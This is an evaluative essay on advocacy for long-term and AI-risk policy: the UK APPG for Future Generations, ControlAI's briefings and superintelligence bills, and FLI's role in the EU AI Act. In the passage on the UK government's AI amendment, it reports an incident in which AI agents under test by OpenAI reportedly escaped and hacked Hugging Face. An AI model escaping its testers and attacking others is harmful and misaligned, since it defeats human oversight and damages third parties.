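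The redrafted bill came first in the 2021 ballot for private members' bills in the Lords, and only three peers spoke against it in debate. But Brian and Hilton later that year concluded that the secretariat should spend less time on the bill and look for smaller changes in the same direction. The campaign had taken about a quarter of staff time since 2019. Hilton's review lists it among the group's projects but not among its policy successes.

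### The Lords committee and the national risk assessment

The secretariat had better results with a narrower subject. Rees and 16 other members of the group asked the House of Lords to investigate how the UK prepares for future risks, and in April 2020 the Lords agreed to set up a committee for one year. It was one of three such committees created that year. Unlike an APPG, such a committee has a parliamentary clerk and the power to demand witnesses and papers, and the government responds to its recommendations. The secretariat believed nobody else was asking for a general inquiry into risk management, which makes its claim to have made a difference fairly plausible.

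Hilton and Baylon also wrote a paper on the lessons of Covid-19 for national risk management. They recruited a Conservative MP and a Labour MP to write forewords and circulated the paper among officials. In November 2020, Cabinet Office staff told them by email that the government would review the method behind its national risk assessment. In March 2021, the government publicly committed "to review our approach to risk assessment" in its review of security and foreign policy. The deputy national security adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing.

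The email and the letter are much better evidence than a list of meetings because they connect officials to the paper, but they show only that it contributed. Brian and Hilton admitted that the ease of their success made them less sure they had caused it. Before writing the paper, they would have put the chance of such a review happening without it at under 10%. Afterwards they put it at about a third, because officials might already have been planning what the paper recommended.

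By December 2025, the government's risk assessment had changed in some of the ways the paper had asked for. Judging from the public version, Hilton found that the government now considered some risks over five years instead of two and seemed to rely less on "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, which Hilton considers misleading. However, the public register still left out very unlikely disasters, such as a super-volcanic eruption, and risks from AI, which the government discussed in a separate analysis of chronic risks.

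There was less progress on who answers for mistakes. The Cabinet Office had appointed a head of resilience, but the post had no statutory powers and no oversight of risk management. In 2023 the government promised to let outside experts challenge the assessment, but Hilton found no sign that it had. Ministers promised outside scrutiny again in July 2025. The secretariat had hoped the rules on public spending would do more for long-term resilience, but they had not visibly changed. Hilton's judgement is provisional because much of this work happens out of public view.

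### From Westminster to Edinburgh

The Scottish campaign began at one of the group's events. Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP and a vice-chair of the APPG, wanted a future-generations law for Scotland, where the SNP governed. The secretariat introduced her to Sophie Howe, then the Welsh commissioner, and helped her draft a resolution, which the SNP conference passed in November 2020. The secretariat then arranged for Whitford to meet Carnegie UK, Oxfam Scotland and the Wellbeing Economy Alliance, hoping their support would help get the policy into the party's manifesto.

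The SNP promised a law in its manifesto for the 2021 election, and the Scottish Government's programme for 2021–22 included a Future Generations Commissioner. A small office in London had reached a devolved government through the SNP, which had members in both parliaments, but it had much less control over what happened next. The manifesto called the proposal a "Wellbeing and Sustainable Development" bill, a title that Brian and Hilton attribute to the Scottish charities' preferences.

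The Scottish Government began consulting on a bill in December 2023 and abandoned it in October 2024. Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, had been preparing her own bill, partly because she thought ministers were moving too slowly, and introduced it in March 2025. By then the proposal had moved far from existential risk as the Cambridge researchers understood it. The *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill Policy Memorandum* (2025) gives Boyack's main reasons as climate change, the use of natural resources and short-termism in public services.

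A majority of the committee that examined the bill opposed it. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025), members supported the bill's aims but thought the commissioner would overlap with existing watchdogs. Estimates of the commissioner's running costs ranged from about £676,000 to £1.75 million a year. Parliament had also resolved in September 2025 not to create more commissioners of this type. On 22 January 2026 the Scottish Parliament (2026) rejected the bill by 91 votes to 25. Pickering reported in *SNP vote down Boyack’s Bill* that Boyack complained the SNP had voted down a bill it had promised in its manifesto.

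### The scores, five years later

Hilton finished reviewing the group's record a month before that vote. The review rates how far each change advanced the group's goals (impact). It also gives percentages for the group's share of the outside work behind the change (attribution) and for the chance that the change depended on the group (counterfactual).

| Claimed success | Impact | Attribution | Counterfactual |
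|---|---|---|---|
| Lords committee and review of risk assessment | High in 2021, medium in 2025 | 85% in 2021, 50% in 2025 | 67% in both years |
| Plan for a Scottish commissioner | Medium in 2021, low in 2025 | 95% in 2021, 45% in 2025 | 95% in both years |
| Foresight group in Ukraine's parliament | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

In the first row, the 2021 scores cover only the review of risk assessment, while the 2025 scores also cover the Lords committee. The Ukrainian group, which includes members of several factions, began in May 2022, after Baylon had taken over most of the work. It was still active in 2025, but Hilton had no part in it and did not look at it closely.

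Hilton cut both attribution scores because other organisations had done much of the later work. These reductions are credible because they count against Hilton. The unchanged 95% for Scotland is harder to interpret. The secretariat may well have been necessary for the SNP's promise in 2021. But the promise produced no commissioner, so the group had no counterfactual impact on Scottish law when Parliament voted in 2026.

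In 2021, Brian and Hilton estimated that the group produced one major policy success for every £35,000 it spent. They based this on spending of £101,500 and three successes: the committee, the promised review and the Scottish plan. Hilton later treated the first two as one item of medium value, and the third has since failed. A fairer figure is therefore about £100,000 for one moderate improvement in how the UK assesses risk, with other groups deserving half the credit. That would still be cheap if better assessments lead to better preparation, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

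With hindsight, Hilton would have made more specific requests. The group's record supports this, since the changes that were put into practice, such as looking five years ahead, were narrow and technical, while attempts to make governments more far-sighted in general took years and achieved little. But there are only a few cases, and the timing helped, because Hilton and Baylon published their paper during a pandemic, when ministers had an obvious reason to reconsider how they assessed risk. ControlAI's later briefings of parliamentarians, which cover only AI, are another test of specific requests.

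Hilton also stresses that a government's commitment is not yet a policy change, so somebody has to follow it up. Other organisations followed up on risk assessment, and practice improved. Follow-up seems to be necessary but not enough on its own. In Scotland, ministers changed their minds even though charities kept campaigning and Boyack brought a bill.

The 2021 report advised other groups to push for changes that governments would make if pushed. It added that there is no benefit in pushing for things that would happen anyway. Following both pieces of advice is difficult because it is hard to tell from outside a government whether a change needs a push.

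### What happened when one person was away

The group was cheap to run because it had few staff, but this also made it fragile. Hilton could not raise enough money to expand, took another job in February 2021 and cut back to one day a week. Brian resigned in March 2022. Baylon began working full-time on the group late that year, and the group began to focus more on defence, scenario planning and Ukraine. Hilton thinks the funders may for a while have paid for work that did not closely match their interests, and regrets not warning them more clearly.

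Early in 2024, Baylon went to the United States to care for her family after an emergency. The group had no steady income to hire a replacement. Without a secretariat, it ceased to exist and lost its official registration in March 2024. Baylon began rebuilding it in mid-2025, and it registered again and resumed events in November. Hilton records no significant impact between January 2024 and October 2025.

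The group's secretariat began an inquiry into long-term policymaking in 2019 and took evidence from former heads of the civil service and the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton, among others. At the end of 2025 the report was still an unpublished draft, and so out of date that it needed rewriting. Based on the secretariat's estimates of staff time, the inquiry had cost roughly £14,000 by June 2021, excluding its events.

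Donors seem to have paid more attention to the low cost than to the danger. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, used to recommend the group because another evaluator, Founders Pledge, had praised its cost-effectiveness. Hilton believes the staff could have done little differently. A funder could have done more, for example by paying for a reserve to cover an absence of several months. The policy changes on risk assessment did not depend on the organisation's survival.

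### Two accounts of the same work

*Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's CSER case study for the national research assessment, presents the APPG as one of the most tangible results of the centre's policy work. The case study differs from Hilton's review on several points.

Accounts differ on who founded the group. The university credits CSER researchers with creating it on the recommendation of a paper published in 2018. But CSER itself credited Cambridge students when it announced the group in January 2018, and the group had existed since October 2017, before the paper was published. The accounts are partly compatible, because Natalie Jones was both a doctoral student and a CSER affiliate, and a draft of the paper was presumably available earlier. Still, the university's case study makes a student initiative sound like the work of CSER's staff.

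The case study also cites Bird's statement that the campaign would not have started, and the draft bill would not exist, without CSER. The secretariat was more cautious, writing in its first report that Bird already had plans for a bill in March 2019 and that it was unclear how far the bill would have progressed without the group's staff. Wales had also provided a working model since 2015. CSER may have given Bird ideas and expert help with drafting, but a statement from the group's co-chair is weak evidence that the campaign depended on CSER.

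The two documents differ most in what they count as success. The university's examples include five events in Parliament, advice to civil servants, mentions in debates, the launch of the inquiry and the draft bill. Most of these are activities or early outputs, and the inquiry was still unpublished years later. The case study does not mention the Lords committee, which is part of the record that has held up best. The timing of the submission or the form's word limit may explain the omission. Hilton complains that policy groups often report meetings and press mentions as if they were impact, and parts of the case study fit that description.

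The university's case study also describes CSER's work as lobbying, whereas the APPG's reports state that the APPG is not a lobby group and only supports parliamentarians. "Lobbying" seems more accurate, because the secretariat wrote speeches, drafted a party resolution and campaigned for a bill.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and "Future Proof"

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that advises officials on extreme risks, was one of the organisations that carried on the work on risk. In June 2021 it published "Future Proof", a report on making the UK more resilient to extreme risks. Hilton was a contributing author, and the APPG held a launch event for parliamentarians. Brian and Hilton wrote that ideas developed for the report became the basis of much of CLTR's later campaigning.

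The government soon started moving in a similar direction. In 2021 it asked for evidence on a national resilience strategy. In the speech launching this request, the Cabinet Office minister Penny Mordaunt mentioned CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and, in Brian and Hilton's view, borrowed central themes from "Future Proof". Over the next few years, the government introduced a resilience framework, created the post of head of resilience and promised outside scrutiny.

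The speech shows that people around the minister knew of the field's work, but not that the report caused any particular recommendation to become policy. Brian and Hilton remained sceptical about their own part in the strategy because they lacked direct evidence. Covid-19 had given the government its own reasons to care about resilience, and parliamentary committees were holding inquiries into the same problems. The best evidence of CLTR's influence is that Hilton reduced the APPG's share of the credit for better risk assessment to 50%, naming CLTR among those who had pressed the government to act. This does not separate the effect of "Future Proof" from that of the think tank's private advice. Hilton worked on both "Future Proof" and the earlier risk paper, so a funder who counted them as two independent successes could easily be paying twice for the same change.

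CLTR argues that Britain can matter more than its size suggests, as a "national policy test-bed and trendsetter", a convener of other countries and an ally of the United States and the EU. The government showed some of this convening ability in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and both the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. An APPG or a devolved government would have lacked the diplomatic standing to do this.

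The test-bed idea has worked less well inside the UK. Wales tried a future-generations law first, and its neighbours studied the results. The Welsh commissioner inspired Boyack's bill. But the committee examining it also read an April 2025 finding by the Auditor General for Wales that the Act had changed some decisions but "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Calvin Jones told the committee that this was unsurprising, because the commissioner had 20 or 30 staff and about £4 million a year to influence a devolved budget of £30 billion. Members of the Scottish Parliament therefore had to decide on the bill without knowing whether such laws are weak or Wales had spent too little on this one.

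## ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers in the UK, Canada, Germany and the US

ControlAI began briefing UK lawmakers in late 2024. It talks to them only about the danger that superintelligence could cause human extinction, whereas the APPG for Future Generations asked parliamentarians to care about the long term in general. By early 2026, ControlAI was briefing lawmakers in four countries with fewer than 15 staff.

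Under what ControlAI calls its Direct Institutional Plan, staff design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then try to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and ask each to take a public position. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), argued that countries will not accept the costs of preventing superintelligence until their decision-makers understand the danger. Miotti expects that once enough of them do, a coalition of countries will ban superintelligence at home and enforce an international agreement with inspections and sanctions.

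### From a cold email to a bill

The work with lawmakers has five stages. Advisers first contact politicians they do not know. In the UK, they started with no contacts in Parliament and approached every lawmaker. They brief anyone who agrees to meet on extinction risk, online or in person, and then ask them to sign the campaign's statement. Next, ControlAI encourages supporters to speak publicly. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026), for example, the Labour peer Lord Hunt urged the UK to lead an international pause and cited ControlAI among those demanding one. The last stage is parliamentary action, such as a debate, an amendment or a bill.

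UK signatories endorse a short statement in which they note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company bosses have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They agree that specialised AI helps growth and public services, while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. When ControlAI first showed them the text, MPs and their staff predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

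Lawmakers can sign ControlAI's statement and still oppose the prohibition that the group calls for on its main campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*. The statement calls for regulation, not a ban, and attributes the warning about extinction to other people. Supporters also have their own aims. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading the campaign in the House of Lords, said in an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) that she wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, but also to invest seriously in Britain's own AI capabilities.

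### The UK results to May 2026

In a comparison of UK campaigns, lgonza and a co-author give the fullest figures. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians from several parties had signed on to ControlAI's campaign. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI signed afterwards.

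The conversion rate does not account for all the signatures. If all 160 meetings were with people who had not yet signed, a 48.5% rate would give about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so must have come by email or before a meeting began. Constituents sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, which produced only an estimated 5 to 10 signatures. The rate also covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more receptive than the majority who did not.

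Roughly three full-time advisers did the UK parliamentary work over 16 months, or four adviser-years in total:

125 / (3 × 16/12) = 125 / 4 ≈ 31 signatories per adviser-year.

The figure is about 23 for Westminster signatories alone. ControlAI has also dated its first briefings to September 2024, three months earlier than lgonza does, which lowers the overall figure to 25. These calculations exclude the other 6 to 12 employees, some of whom ran the media work and online tools that supported the advisers.

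### What devolved legislators can do about frontier AI

Signatories in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have less power to regulate AI than signatories in the UK Parliament. The Scotland Act 1998 reserves national security, product safety, data protection and internet services to the UK Parliament. It does not name AI, but these subjects together cover almost any law on how a company trains or releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models). Wales and Northern Ireland face broadly similar limits.

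Devolved legislatures can set rules for AI in the hospitals and schools they fund, and their governments control planning permission for data centres. Refusing permission would keep a data centre out of Scotland, but the company could build it in England or abroad. On frontier AI, devolved legislators can help ControlAI mainly by proposing motions, questioning ministers and pressing party colleagues at Westminster. Some will later become MPs.

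Parliament's own power is limited too. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) points out that the UK has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Parliament can regulate research and data centres in the UK and sales to British customers, but it cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas.

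### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight UK campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest they had found. The table shows the four campaigns that are easiest to compare, including ControlAI. The rates in the last column come from dividing the signatures by lgonza's estimates of parliamentary staff.

| Campaign | Support | Time | Per year | Per parliamentary staff-year |
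|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI recruited supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament, so it may have recruited more supporters per staff member. The Big Ask gained more signatures per year than either but needed far more staff. Average rates also make young campaigns look faster, because the most sympathetic politicians tend to sign first. Comparing each campaign's first 16 months would be fairer.

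The other five campaigns are harder to compare. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, and the Conservative Environment Network built their lists over decades and asked for much less. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of MPs recruiting other MPs. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, or 6.8% of all councillors. lgonza puts ControlAI's share of all parliamentarians at 8.9%. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the size of Westminster alone, but 32 of the 125 signatories are from elsewhere. The 93 at Westminster make up about 6.6% of that total, slightly below the councillor campaign's share.

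lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that some of ControlAI's staff founded and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism. They also chose the eight comparators themselves. Most were well-known successes, which makes the test harder for ControlAI, but without failed campaigns the comparison cannot show how often early signatures lead to anything.

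Some signatures also mean more than others. The Big Ask collected names on an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that an MP can sign with almost no effort or political risk. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as more demanding because superintelligence was an unfamiliar subject. However, a Labour MP who signed ControlAI's statement was asking a Labour government to keep a promise, while Zero Hour's supporters backed a specific bill. Results in law are a better measure, and the Big Ask achieved far more there. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and it became the Climate Change Act 2008. ControlAI had no comparable commitment from ministers after a similar period, though Friends of the Earth had about 200,000 letter-writers and a public that already accepted the problem.

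### Backbenchers and ministers

lgonza counted at least 530 UK ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other pro-AI organisations between October 2024 and December 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held 314 of these, or about five a week, and none with ControlAI. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while all non-industry groups combined had 28.

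Comparing 530 ministerial meetings with one exaggerates ControlAI's disadvantage. The larger figure covers more than 50 organisations, averaging about ten meetings each, and ministers discuss investment and public contracts with companies as well as regulation. ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers, and its briefing of the prime minister's office would not appear in the ministerial records if only advisers attended. Companies may have met far more backbenchers than ControlAI did, but MPs do not have to publish their meetings, so the industry's total cannot be compared with ControlAI's 160.

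Even so, ControlAI has had the least success in government, where the decisions are made. The government usually has a majority in the Commons, so backbenchers can rarely change the law unless ministers agree. The APPG's most lasting result, for example, came through Cabinet Office officials.

### Amendment NC12

By January 2026 ControlAI's campaign had led to two debates on superintelligence in the House of Lords. Peers could question ministers and put their views on record, but neither debate could change the law.

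On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. Campaigners and journalists called it a "kill switch".

NC12 would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise responding to an order. Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that the power would cover both AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in UK data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

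The text of the clause, in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), was narrower than that. A minister could have ordered a shutdown only after an AI system had helped cause a security or operational failure in an important network, and only if that failure posed a catastrophic risk. The system also had to be available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. The power would apparently not have covered a dangerous model that a company was still developing in private. Superintelligence appeared only in a list of possible causes of emergencies, on which the minister would have had to report every six months. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents this wording as potentially the first definition of superintelligence in law.

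MPs debated the bill on 16 June 2026. They rejected all three amendments they voted on, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Commons never voted on NC12, the kill switch proposal, and passed the bill without it.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, tried again in the House of Lords, but the government rejected the proposal. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access at home would not prevent misuse elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This is a good objection to relying on a British switch to stop a model that runs abroad, but a weaker objection to shutting down a British data centre during an attack.

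On 19 October the government proposed its own AI amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow later. Smith, who opposes the clause, read it as a broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The clause MPs debated in late November sounds more modest in *Cyber security*, an article by Miller, whose company sells AI monitoring. Miller says it lets the government gather information after an incident where someone loses control of an AI agent. A committee chair asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

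This evidence suggests that ControlAI can claim little credit for the government's clause. Sobel had raised AI in connection with the same bill months earlier, but Miller reports that people widely attribute the clause to an incident in the summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked the company Hugging Face. The clause also contains no power to shut anything down. It is a narrow, technical change, like those that followed the APPG's work, whereas NC12's supporters asked ministers to accept a drastic new power.

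### The bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI had meanwhile drafted a bill to ban superintelligence and used its website to invite MPs to introduce it. Sobel did so on 8 September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or bypass human authorities. It would prohibit anyone from developing or operating such a system in the UK and restrict the resources that could help create one.

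Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories also asked Burnham to seek an international agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The letter is better evidence of commitment than the original statement because its signatories asked for an actual ban. Their number also compares well with the 93 Westminster signatures in May, though the two lists may include different people.

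The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher introduce a bill with a short speech but does not guarantee it further time. Bills from MPs who won places in an annual ballot take priority. Parliament listed the second reading for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further without the government's support. According to the same article, the comprehensive AI law expected from Labour had still not appeared, so even the request in the original statement remained unmet.

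Burnham's position had changed by the end of November. He told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that controlling it would be Britain's main goal at the G20, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles for a proposed "Manchester Compact", including human control and independent checks on developers, but does not propose a ban. The prime minister also created a cabinet committee on AI and promised to chair it.

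Burnham is now seeking an international agreement through the G20, which is half of what the letter's signatories had asked for. It is uncertain whether they influenced his decision. He cited warnings from the government's AI Security Institute and had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an AI-assisted cyber-attack had recently disrupted a government department. Two years of briefings may have made it easier for a prime minister to raise the subject in front of MPs, but he would probably have had to address it anyway because of the institute's warnings and the attack. By contrast, Sobel's bill would very probably not exist without ControlAI, which wrote the text and looked for a sponsor.

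### Early results in Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI calls the UK its proof of concept and plans to work in every G7 country. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works. The table combines figures from Andrea and lgonza with later events in the UK.

| Country | Staff on this work | Lawmakers met | Action obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | About 3 | More than 160 meetings in 16 months | 125 signatures, two Lords debates, an amendment that never reached a vote and a bill without government support |
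| Canada | 1 | 100 in about nine months | Several parliamentary hearings |
| Germany | 1 | No separate figure; Germany and Canada together passed 100 by March 2026 | None reported by May 2026 |
| United States | About 1.2 | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, in about nine months | None reported by May 2026 |

Lawmakers were easiest to reach in Canada, where one employee met them at a rate of about 133 a year, compared with about 40 meetings a year for each British adviser and 20 members of Congress for each American one. Miotti also testified at Canadian hearings, as did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two American organisations concerned with AI risk. Hearings let legislators question witnesses and publish recommendations, but the government can ignore those recommendations, and ControlAI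 has not identified any change in Canadian policy.

In the United States, ControlAI mostly meets staff. This matters less than it would in London, because members of Congress have much larger offices and rely on them for policy advice. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti reported sharing a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026, and both were in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Unlike Miotti's draft, their bills would also pause other advanced AI development.

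The British bill cannot have been a tested model for the American ones, because on the day Sobel introduced it, Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, was already describing efforts in both countries. If the bills are similar, it may be because ControlAI offered drafts in both countries.

### Does the method depend on Westminster?

ControlAI's method of getting meetings seems to work in several countries. The group started from scratch in each and still reached many offices with one or two people. Miotti considers this proof that the method can be repeated. That is a fair conclusion about getting meetings, but there are no published conversion rates for countries other than the UK, and the political systems differ in ways that matter at later stages.

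About half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories are members of the House of Lords. Peers hold their seats for life and don't face election, so they can take up a strange-sounding cause at little risk. Many have also been ministers or senior officials. Canada's Senate is the closest equivalent, because its members are also appointed and many sit as independents. Germany and the United States have no comparable group, because German state governments send their own representatives to the upper house and American senators must win expensive elections.

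Backbenchers in the UK can also propose amendments and introduce bills without their party's permission. Canadian MPs have similar rights, although they depend on a lottery for debating time. In Germany, a bill from members of the Bundestag needs the support of a parliamentary group or 5% of the members, so a supporter like Sobel could not introduce one alone. ControlAI would have to persuade a party's specialists first, which would probably require fewer but longer relationships than in its British campaign.

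Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so sponsors are easy to find in Washington, but the bill then needs approval from a committee, both chambers and normally the president. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. ControlAI could gain the most power over the risk in the US, yet it had only 1.2 staff there in the spring of 2026, fewer than half as many as in the UK.

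## The EU AI Act: influence through Brussels and through national capitals

The EU already has the kind of binding rules on the most powerful AI models that ControlAI's British supporters are still asking for. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, and the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025. The first draft, published in April 2021, did not include them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lobbied for them, but so did people with different concerns, and ChatGPT appeared halfway through the negotiations, so it is hard to tell how much the existential-risk groups achieved.

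### Where outsiders can enter

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of a law. Anyone can answer its public consultations, and larger organisations also meet its officials. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions to the 2020 consultation on AI, so each submission competed with hundreds of others. FLI commented before the draft Act appeared, according to its project page *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*. Cambridge researchers from CSER commented afterwards in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021).

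The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, then each prepare their own version. In Parliament, a member called a rapporteur leads the work on each bill. The AI Act had two, Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania. Other committees can give opinions. Members' advisers do much of the detailed work, so a group can have some effect by persuading one adviser.

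In the Council, officials from national ministries review the text article by article, and the country holding the six-month presidency drafts the compromises. Denmark's comments on the first 29 articles, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), are a typical contribution. A group that wants to change Denmark's comments has to talk to officials in Copenhagen.

Negotiators from the three institutions then settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues. Outsiders need someone to show them the drafts, which favours those with the most contacts. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, found that Microsoft was responding to a new proposal on 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported it. Meta sent governments a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' own, with its preferred wording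 for dozens of articles.

Lobbying continues after the law passes, because the Commission and two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, still have to work out the details. An anonymous participant in technical standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company may have one employee on a committee and also pay six or seven consultants who don't have to name their clients. Few charities can afford to pay that many people to work on standards.

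### From no rules to binding duties

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have no single use.

The Slovenian presidency added an article on general-purpose systems in late 2021, but it left most duties with companies that adapted such systems for a particular purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) argued that the duties should fall mainly on the original developers, because they understand their systems best and small European firms could not check those systems. It also asked for independent assessment before release.

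OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Days later, the Council agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to decide how. In March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. After heavy lobbying, Parliament chose lighter duties for "foundation models", which other companies can build on.

In July 2023, FLI set out its position on the trilogues in *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023). FLI wanted one set of rules for all general-purpose systems because it feared that a separate category for foundation models would encourage developers to stop European firms from building on their models. The Future Society, another non-profit working on AI governance, favoured tiers, with the strictest rules for the most capable models. It estimated that about ten companies would be in the top tier.

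Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Parliament approved the law by 523 votes to 46. The final text drops the category of foundation models, as FLI wanted, but has two tiers, as The Future Society wanted.

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

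| What FLI asked for | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI covered whatever its eventual use | Yes |
| Main duties on the original developer | Yes, though companies that substantially modify a model can take on duties too |
| Assessment of misuse and new risks | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Independent assessment before release | No; developers may do the testing themselves |
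| Checks on who is using a model ("know your customer") | No |
| A new EU agency for AI | An AI Office inside the Commission |
| A ban on manipulative AI that goes beyond "subliminal" methods | Yes |

FLI was most successful with its requests about which models and companies the law should cover. It was less successful with its stricter requests, particularly for independent assessment, which Microsoft and Google had opposed.

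### How much credit FLI can claim

FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021 with a team of three, including a former Dutch diplomat. Its papers show what it wanted and when, but not whether anyone acted because of them. Some outside evidence suggests that people listened. According to a NEWS.am summary, Politico reported in November 2022 that FLI had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise.

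That report appeared before ChatGPT became a political issue, so FLI was not simply benefiting from the publicity. But others were already involved. In its own paper, FLI credits the Slovenian presidency with introducing the subject and notes that Voss had suggested something similar to its definition. It also borrows the argument about small firms from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI.

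Researchers who worried about discrimination and corporate power also wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and institutions supported the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. If their pressure would have been enough without FLI, FLI made little difference to whether the law covered general-purpose AI, however good its work was.

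Benifei told Fortune (2023) that the law was about everyday life and "not apocalyptic scenarios". This is good evidence that fear of extinction didn't persuade Parliament, but weaker evidence against FLI's influence, because FLI's May 2022 paper doesn't mention extinction. It discusses bias, dangerous chatbot advice and the burden on small companies, and only the 2023 paper adds chemical and biological weapons. ControlAI takes the opposite approach in Britain. FLI's approach fitted a product safety law the EU was writing anyway, whereas ControlAI has had to persuade a government to begin legislating.

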